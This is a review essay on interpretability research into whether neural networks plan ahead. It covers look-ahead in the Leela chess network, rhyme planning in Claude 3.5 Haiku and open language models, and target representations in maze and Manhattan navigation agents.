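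Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on a certain square, the rook heads could carry information from that square to the squares the rook would attack from there. Blocking this flow, while leaving the link to the rook's present square intact, cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow out of a random square, had little effect. The test used only lines longer than three moves, so that the third move had consequences to analyse. This may be their strongest evidence of look-ahead, since merely marking a square as important would not require tracing how a piece would move from it.

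Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Given the landing square *t* of the first move, it scores every square *y* by

(*U* *h*ᵧ) · (*V* *h*ₜ),

where *h*ᵧ and *h*ₜ are the activations of the two squares and *U* and *V* are learned matrices. This copies the way an attention head compares two squares. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, while the same probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela managed 15%. Such high accuracy is possible only because every puzzle has one clearly best line and Leela solves it. In a quiet position with several reasonable replies, no probe could do as well.

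### The choice of puzzles

All of this evidence comes from hard positions that Leela solved, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. They set their filters by inspecting a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results of the experiments, so the selection probably didn't create the effects. How often the effects occur in ordinary games is still unknown.

The filters also favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn takes the knight on g6. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects are generally much weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ. For L12H12 the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one that seemed important.

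Jenner and colleagues reply that sacrifices may be "inherently more interesting" for Leela, or that some of the components they found may specialise in sacrifices. They also checked whether the shared square had led them to credit the player's move with an effect that came from the opponent's. Apparently it hadn't, because the landing square of the opponent's move had little effect in puzzles where the squares differ. Apart from L12H12, the tests also gave the same broad pattern in both groups of puzzles. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the finding. A mechanism specialised in sacrifices is still look-ahead if it represents the follow-up and uses it, but it is much less like a procedure for working out any line in any position.

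Filtering with a weak network may also leave in positions that Leela solves with shallow patterns. Leela has about 280 times as many weights, so it has room for many such patterns that the weak network couldn't store. One might be "a knight can be sacrificed beside the king, and a rook can reach the opened file". A network using that pattern would also depend on h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. The results for piece-movement heads make a fixed pattern less likely, but they don't rule out a large collection of fairly elaborate ones.

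### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) separated the kinds of puzzle that Jenner and colleagues had mostly pooled. Cruz labeled each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land, numbering each new square in order. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123, all three squares differ. In a 122, the third move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved.

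Patching the landing square of the third move had the strongest effect in type 112 puzzles, less in type 123 and least in type 122. The head L12H12 had a strong effect in type 112 puzzles, but no single head did in types 123 and 122. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more active in lines that did not. These large differences bear out the suspicion that the 2024 averages depended heavily on the mix of puzzles.

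The same pattern later appeared in longer lines. In an 11223 puzzle, a piece lands on a square and the opponent captures it, the same happens on a second square, and the fifth move lands on a third. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect. In an 11233 puzzle, where the fifth move is a recapture, patching that square had almost no effect. Cruz infers that the network applies similar machinery to moves three, five and seven, and that this machinery responds more to the arrangement of squares than to how far ahead the move is. A mechanism reusable at different depths would be more like an algorithm than a separate rule for each situation. The pattern has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, for example, L12H12 carried information from the third move, although Cruz expected it to come mainly from the fifth.

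Cruz reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, counting both players' turns, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. The evidence for the seventh move is thin, since the probe for it did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching had a small effect. The evidence for the fifth move is considerably stronger, at least in some types of puzzle.

Jenner and colleagues had looked at one line at a time, so Cruz also searched for positions where Leela split its probability between two lines. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30% and, after either one, give high probability to each of the next two moves. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, and the main line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified.

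When Cruz patched the landing square of the third move in one of the two lines, Leela often became more likely to start the other line. L12H12 seemed to carry information backwards along each line separately. The groups of puzzles were small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in the results he shows, and the effects varied between groups. Still, this is fair evidence that Leela can represent two lines at once and that each supports its own first move.

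It is weaker evidence that Leela compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that weakens line B automatically makes A more likely. The experiment comes close to a direct test of evaluation, because the patched activations come from a board on which line B no longer works. But the patch could make A more likely either by passing on information that line B now ends badly or by simply erasing the end of line B. Only the first would show that the network chooses by predicted outcome. Cruz writes that he cannot definitively say whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

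### When the network drops the right move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which removes the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes what remains to the output, to find the move the network would rank first at that depth. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Using nearly the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

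Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there and the middle layers find the right move by luck. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the right move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. These results also resolve part of the objection about selection, since the effects evidently don't depend on choosing puzzles that Leela solves.

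The researchers conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in these puzzles. In their appendix, they counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares, which held in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. To measure how often the middle-layer solution depends on look-ahead, they used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the L12H12 link displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. These are lower bounds because information can take other paths. But in more than half of the 2,068 puzzles, nobody has yet shown that look-ahead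 produced the answer that the network later dropped.

Leela usually replaces the right move with a safer one. In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers apply a learned preference for safe play. They measured such preferences with Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose hand-written formulas score things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they averaged the change in a score across moves, weighting each move by the probability the layer gives it. Late layers did increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

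They then built steering vectors to weaken these preferences. The best one, applied one layer before the end, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129, while random vectors gave no comparable gain. So the preference for safety very probably contributes to the failures. The 71.7% may still overstate how often this preference suppresses a solution the network has already found, because the same vector also let the network solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Weakening the preference helps on puzzles generally, since bold moves often solve them.

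The training objective does not seem to be at fault. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, it ranked the correct move first in 99.4% of them, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. More likely, caution works well in most games and the network applies it too widely. The last layer still improves play overall, since removing it lowers Leela's rating by about 600 points.

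Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a copy of BT4, a newer Leela network, on puzzles alone. The copy's puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but in 1,000 games against the original it lost 730 and won 169. Solving more tactical puzzles evidently doesn't make a network a better player, which is another reason not to treat puzzles as typical of chess.

Forgotten puzzles show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. This makes overridden look-ahead a hard case for any method of detecting planning. The puzzles also show that finding a look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict what the network will do. For example, someone who knew only how L12H12 works would predict the sacrifice, but Leela would play the quiet move.

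### Is there a search inside?

Search, in the sense used for the Sokoban agent, would require Leela to compare lines of play. The network does choose among candidate moves, and it computes their scores largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke BT4's activations into thousands of simpler features, many of which represent something recognisable, such as the squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on that move. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average. They call this parallel reasoning, and in one example they also recover the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in the older network. But a network that scored each move with its own set of heuristics would also show little overlap, so the result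 doesn't establish that BT4 follows several lines to their ends.

The failures are more informative. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which a queen move gives immediate checkmate. BT4 assigns that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing one of White's own pawns, which plays no part in the mate, raises the queen move's probability to 91.7%. Any procedure that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the mate on the original board. Miłosz and colleagues found that such lapses are very rare when they tested BT4 on forced mates, using about 20,000 positions for each length up to four moves and 4,465 for mates in five.

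| Player's moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved by BT4 in single passes (%) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

The network receives the new board after every move and has to preserve the forced mate at each turn, so longer puzzles give it more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only part of the decline. If the rest of a mate in five is about as hard as an average mate in four, BT4 finds the first move in roughly 58.0 / 77.2, or 75%, of cases. The same estimate for mates in three is 94%. A search limited to a fixed number of layers would also do worse on longer mates, so the decline is compatible both with a shallow search and with patterns that cover short mates better than long ones.

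Unusual positions separate these possibilities better. Cruz looked for puzzles in which two different first moves each force mate in two, but found none among the four million on Lichess. When he built some by hand, Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. A general search three moves deep should find the second mate as easily as the first, while learned patterns might well fail on an arrangement that hardly ever occurs in training. He tried only a few such boards, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but a larger set would be easy to make and would test this directly.

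Leela's value output estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. In the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that it put the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average before the right move, and at 75.6% after it. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. A very small external search that tried both moves and compared the resulting values would therefore nearly always have corrected the mistake. Within a single pass, the network represents the winning line, but neither of its outputs reflects that the position is won.

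Leela therefore meets the definition of look-ahead in some positions, mainly sharp ones with forcing lines, and the evidence is strongest for sacrifices. The evidence that it represents more than one line is reasonable but comes from only a few hundred puzzles. No experiment has yet shown that it evaluates lines by their final positions, and nobody has traced how its weights build a line, as researchers have done for the Sokoban agent. It may have a limited search that these methods can't detect, but the mates it misses make a general search unlikely.

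## Do language models plan ahead when they rhyme?

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, as Leela does for each move. Unlike Leela, it can reuse earlier work, because attention gives each pass access to the activations of previous tokens. If the model forms a plan at one token, the plan can remain available in that token's activations while the model writes the next several words.

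Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for such a plan, because the second line has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model could improvise, writing whatever fits and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, picking the last word early and writing towards it. Both methods can produce good couplets, so the finished text seldom shows which one the model used.

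### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each layer of such a model has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Individual MLP units usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

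A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. From the MLP's input *h* it computes

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), and then *W*₂*z* + *b*₂ as its estimate of the MLP's output.

It is trained to match the real output closely while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. These entries are called features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the output of every later MLP.

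To build an attribution graph for a prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add a correction for its errors, and fix the attention weights at the values the real model computed. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. In the simplest case, a feature with activation *z* that writes in direction *d* adds *z* (*d* · *e*) to a later feature that reads along direction *e*. The graph shows the largest contributions as arrows, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

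Such a graph describes the imitation and may be wrong about the model. It also cannot explain why the model attends to one word and not another, because attention is fixed. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They use the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing the features in the real model.

### A rabbit at the line break

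The researchers' best-known prompt asks for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" traces back to the newline token at the end of the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. The "it" in "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, and these activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The researchers had expected to find improvisation.

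When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the words before the ending, writing about "a powerful habit" with no comparison to an animal. The graph for the word "like" had led back to the same "rabbit" features, so the planned ending seems to have shaped the middle of the line too.

The researchers could also make the model end a line with a word they chose. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", testing each token separately. This changed the last word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line doesn't rhyme with the first, but it leads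 naturally to "green".

These experiments changed only the candidate ending and kept the first line and the rhyme sound the same. A memory of "grab it" alone can't explain why Haiku switched from "rabbit" to "habit", since both words rhyme with it.

The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, which may differ from how often it makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other poems or Haiku does not always plan. Although two candidate words were active together, nobody has shown that Haiku compares the lines they would lead to. By the definitions used for the Sokoban and chess networks, these results are good evidence of look-ahead but weak evidence of full planning.

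### Why a decodable word is not a plan

Researchers who study language models use "planning" more loosely, and usually divide it into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to output that word. In backward planning, the representation also influences the words leading up to it. Suppressing "rabbit" makes the model output "habit" instead, which demonstrates forward planning. It also removes the word "like" from earlier in the line, which demonstrates backward planning.

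Hanna and Ameisen require both, as well as experiments that change the representation. Their model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 shows why. When it has just written 2, a probe could predict the coming 8, but the model needs only the last number and the rule "add two", so it has no representation of 8 to remove.

The example also shows that some interventions don't prove planning. If a researcher replaced the model's representation of 2 with that of 4, all the later numbers would change predictably, but only because the intervention changed what the model represents about the present.

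Forward planning can also occur without affecting the words that lead up to the planned one. When completing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas" and need that representation to output "Austin" later, but it would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use the information a probe can decode, on a task previously used as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3 8B. They then replaced that token's activations, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the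 original one usually still appeared. The models may have recomputed the original animal from the rest of the prompt, which was unchanged, but the information decoded at the last token did not determine the choice.

### One word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task that requires planning only one word beyond the next. They gave open Qwen-3 models inputs like "Someone who handles financial records is". Before writing "an", the model should already represent "accountant" in some form, because most professions take "a". The models ranged from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 14 billion (14B) weights.

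All the models did well when the answer was "a", but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The 14B model wrote it in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated further features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously gotten right. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed greatly improved its performance. Neither change made much difference when the answer was "a". Apparently the models write "a" by default and use the planned noun only to switch to "an".

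Hanna and Ameisen use a second task, in which a model has to write "there is 1 dog left" after a small subtraction, to address the possible objection that "an accountant" is a single stored phrase. A model seems much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit. Small models got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog", so they did not use the number to choose the verb before it. Larger models do this more.

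The ability also varies between tasks. On a similar Spanish task, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few planning features were active. The models seem to learn planning separately for each common situation.

### A late look back at the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the same models on 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Its graphs mostly looked closer to improvisation than Haiku's did, with little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line end made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When the researchers suppressed these features, every model except the smallest rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets it had previously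 rhymed correctly.

Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and adding those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a fair success rate given that they rhyme correctly only 60% of the time without interference.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took the original second line and the one written under steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model finish both. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often from either line. In the 8B and 14B models, steering changed the middle of the line by more than random variation would, but the changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

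A few couplets showed preparation over a short distance, with a feature for a specific word such as "night" active just before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features on ordinary stories, the models sometimes chose earlier words that led naturally to the target word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even the best model produced the word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent all at once in only about 10% of cases.

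### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call implicit planning a "universal mechanism", present in models as small as 1B. They tested 23 open models from four families, up to 32B, without transcoders. For each of ten rhymes they collected 105 first lines and used 85 of them to compute steering vectors:

*s* = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme).

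They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, at whichever layer worked best. Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering.

The test of backward planning removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model fill in that word. For example, the model must complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without the first line, which ended in "brick". If it still produces the right rhyme more often than chance, the earlier words in the second line must be leading to it. This happened in all 23 models, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

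Maar and colleagues' test is cleaner than Hanna and Ameisen's, in which the steered first line was still present and pulled both versions towards the same rhyme, which could hide a modest difference between the two lines. But Maar and colleagues' test does not show that the plan existed at the start of the line. One of their steered lines ends with "bathed in a golden light", where "golden" almost by itself makes "light" predictable. A model that chose the rhyme only three or four words before the end could write that phrase and pass the test.

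Their own analysis of Gemma2 9B suggests that something like this happens. Two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information, accounting for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. They attended to the end of the first line throughout, but usually affected word choice only near the end of the second. This resembles the late look back that Hanna and Ameisen describe.

A larger weakness in the evidence for forward planning is that steering at the last word of the first line cannot distinguish a model that plans its rhyme from one that improvises. Maar and colleagues argue that steering at an early token could not predictably change a later word unless that token held a planning representation. But a representation of the past would have the same effect. Suppose a model improvises, and attends back to "brick" only when it has to produce the rhyme. Steering that changes "brick"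 into something that sounds like "pain" will still change the rhyme, just as replacing 2 with 4 changes every later number in the counting model.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Maar and colleagues gave the models a first line ending in "tight", then steered them at the line break towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a memory of the sound could not favour one over the other. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. This is the closest result in open models to the choice between "rabbit" and "habit", but it comes from a single documented prompt. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning for a particular word may emerge only in larger models.

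They also found planning in answers to questions. When they steered a model from "eye" towards "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This held in all 23 models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small Qwen-3 models fail to write "an", because steering can shift how often a model picks an article without making it reliably pick the right one.

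### The word or the line break

If a model copies the rhyme to the line break and later retrieves it from there, it has at least prepared something before starting the second line. Ma and Rui tested for this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6B to 70B parameters.

In the largest models at least, their probes predicted the coming rhyme word, on average eight tokens away, much better from the line break than from the tokens after it. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B parameters to 38 at 27B. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme information is therefore specific to the task, but the line break might only collect it by attending to the previous line's rhyme word, and the model might not use it later.

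To find out, they patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often patching every layer at one token made the largest model of each family switch to the new rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one (%) | Patch at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

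None of the other 11 models exceeded 7% at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word in early layers to the line break around layer 30, and peaked there at 63% in layer 33. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%), but even its lower end is far above the other models' results.

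The transfer was traced to five attention heads. Copying only the rhyme information that these heads move from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, which is 90% of the peak effect. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

This agrees well with Maar and colleagues, who found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test the Gemma2 family. However, when Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the line break, the model still planned its rhymes well by attending to the last word instead.

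Ma and Rui call the line break in Gemma-3-27B a "causally active planning site". Their experiment shows that the line break carries the rhyme, but not that the model has already chosen a final word. The activations they patched in came from a different first line and may encode only the sound of "fear", not a specific word such as "appear". They also supplied the first few words of the second line and measured only its final rhyme, so they did not test backward planning.

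### The smallest models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as part of a plan only if it points to a later word and subtracting it has three effects: the next word changes, something in between changes, and the later word disappears. No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final token, which suggests that the model improvised the rhyme.

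They did report planning in some of the computer code the same model wrote. In one program, a feature for the "1" in a later expression affected whether the model wrote the comma it needed to continue to that expression. Other cases are less convincing. In one, the earliest "planning" feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the problem statement, about 160 tokens before the choice it affected. Subtracting it may have disrupted how the model read the problem instead of removing a plan.

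Attempts to repeat the Haiku experiment on small models show how much the result depends on which token is tested. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported a replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B because injecting a rhyme word worked at only one token. But that was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme, where the injection would also work on a model that improvises its rhymes without planning ahead. Jacopin corrected the claim in July 2026.

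*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up, tested four models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. Injecting a word at the line break usually made the model write it as the first word of the new line, without changing the rhyme. This may be because the method selected features that make a model write a word immediately, unlike the planned-word features in Haiku. To avoid having to select features, Jacopin also copied all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copied activations. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, not as a refutation of it.

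### How much of this is disagreement?

The studies intervened at different places and counted different changes as planning:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a specific word, at the line break | The line ends in that word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features, at the end of line one | A new rhyme, and a line that makes it easier to reach |
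| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | An average rhyme direction, at the last word or line break | A new rhyme, and a line that suggests it without line one |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | All activations at one token | A new rhyme |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from these choices. In the 2026 studies, changing the end of the first line changes the rhyme, at least in models that rhyme reasonably well. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour in Qwen3 and Llama-3 as conditioning on the rhyme word, and reserve the term "planning site" for the line break. The word "universal" therefore seems too strong. Everywhere they looked, Maar and colleagues found a rhyme that the model can look up and some preparation for it in the second line.

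Studies disagree about how much models prepare for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues found some preparation in every model they tested, including Qwen-3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any in couplets. Preparing only a few words before the rhyme would explain both results, since a phrase like "in the night" passes the test that omits the first line but makes little difference when a steered first line is still present. Nobody seems to have tried deleting the last two, three or four words of each line, instead of only one, which would show how early the line begins to lead towards its rhyme.

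Only the Haiku study has good evidence that a model selects a particular word before starting the line, and outside researchers cannot repeat the study because the model's weights are private. Its results may differ from those for the open models because of Haiku's size, its training or the far larger transcoder used to study it.

Training could matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training always shows the model the correct preceding words. A model that would have led up to "rabbit" badly still predicts it at the end of a line someone else wrote, so training only partly penalizes its failure to plan. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own earlier words, as the Sokoban agents had to continue from the results of their own pushes, and this might encourage more planning. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in models further trained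 to follow instructions, although those models also rhymed better in general. All the models in these studies are well behind the best current ones, which have had much more reinforcement learning, so the weak results from small open models are little evidence of how far ahead today's leading models plan.

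## Maze agents and the sceptical case

Claude 3.5 Haiku may choose "rabbit" as the ending before it starts a line and still have no plan for the words in between. It could pick each one to suit that ending without ever representing the whole line. A sceptic can make the same point about any network that seems to plan. An agent might represent where the goal is and have learned reactions such as "goal to the north-east, north open, go north". It could then travel efficiently through places it has never seen, without forming a sequence of actions or comparing possible futures.

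This account predicts much of the evidence people cite for planning. Probes could read the target from the agent's activations, and changing the target would redirect the agent for many steps. Probes could also predict several of its next moves, because its position, the target and the nearby walls largely determine them. A planner needs a target too, so evidence of a target can't distinguish between the two accounts.

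### A mouse with two targets

An early result shows how much a network can do with a target alone. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by model-free reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, receives the maze as a small colour picture, and keeps no memory between moves. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

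When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes reaches it, sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead, and sometimes does neither. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 runs in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. A simple statistical model predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

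The mouse seems to respond partly to how close things are in the picture, whereas a planner's choices should depend on the number of steps, since straight lines run through walls. Leaving out the straight-line distance from cheese to corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out the number of steps lowered it only to 81.9%. The smaller drop is weak evidence that steps matter less, because the step and straight-line distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.89) and either can substitute for the other.

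To find where the network represents the cheese, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of these channels with ones from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, though they probably carry other information too.

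Editing these channels can send the mouse to a square with no cheese. In the simplest version, the researchers set one activation in one channel to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They did not report how often it arrived. For a target *n* steps away, they took the probabilities of the *n* moves on the direct path and computed the geometric mean,

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

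In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 on this measure over all target squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. These averages are not success rates. If each move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the whole path without deviating only 2.6% of the time, although it might also stray and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to steer the mouse to, as one would expect if the corner still attracted it.

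Mini and colleagues also made two steering vectors by subtraction. For the cheese vector, they placed the mouse at its starting square and ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

Subtracting this vector from the activations on every move greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square in 100 mazes. The subtraction has to work at the starting square, because it gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. It could have failed elsewhere, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more.

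The top-right vector requires a second version of the maze, edited so that the mouse can reach a square higher up in the top-right corner:

top-right vector = activations for the edited maze − activations for the original maze.

Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. When the researchers added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects.

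This is good evidence that a network can hold a target in a form that drives its behaviour, and that it can hold more than one. It reveals much less about whether the network plans a route. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector led to the same moves as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to more or less hide the cheese from the agent. A planner and a purely reactive agent would both ignore cheese they could not detect, and both would change direction if the cheese seemed to be somewhere else.

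The mouse also never has to choose between two routes to the same place, because the mazes have no loops and only one direct path connects any two squares. Heading straight for the target soon leads into a dead end, so the network must somehow take account of the walls, and it may well work out a path in its later layers. But Mini and colleagues intervened on the target and did not look for a path. Researchers have since measured the local learning coefficient on a similar cheese task, where a change in the coefficient could reflect a new target just as easily as a new ability to plan.

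### Finding the way with a compass

Navigating a city may take little more than a target and some reactions. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) analysed a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan's streets. It predicts a taxi's next turn from its origin, its destination and its turns so far.

The network keeps track of which of 4,516 intersections the taxi has reached, and its representation of each intersection raises the probability of the turns that are legal there. A separate representation, which the researchers call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination and favours turns towards it. When the researchers set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the taxi became much worse at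 reaching distant destinations.

This mechanism doesn't require a route. The network still reached its destination on 81% of test rides, even though the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. It may also have some ability to plan that Beckmann and colleagues did not find, but their results don't seem to require that explanation. Turning towards the destination is seldom a serious mistake in Manhattan, but navigating by direction alone would work far less well in a maze.

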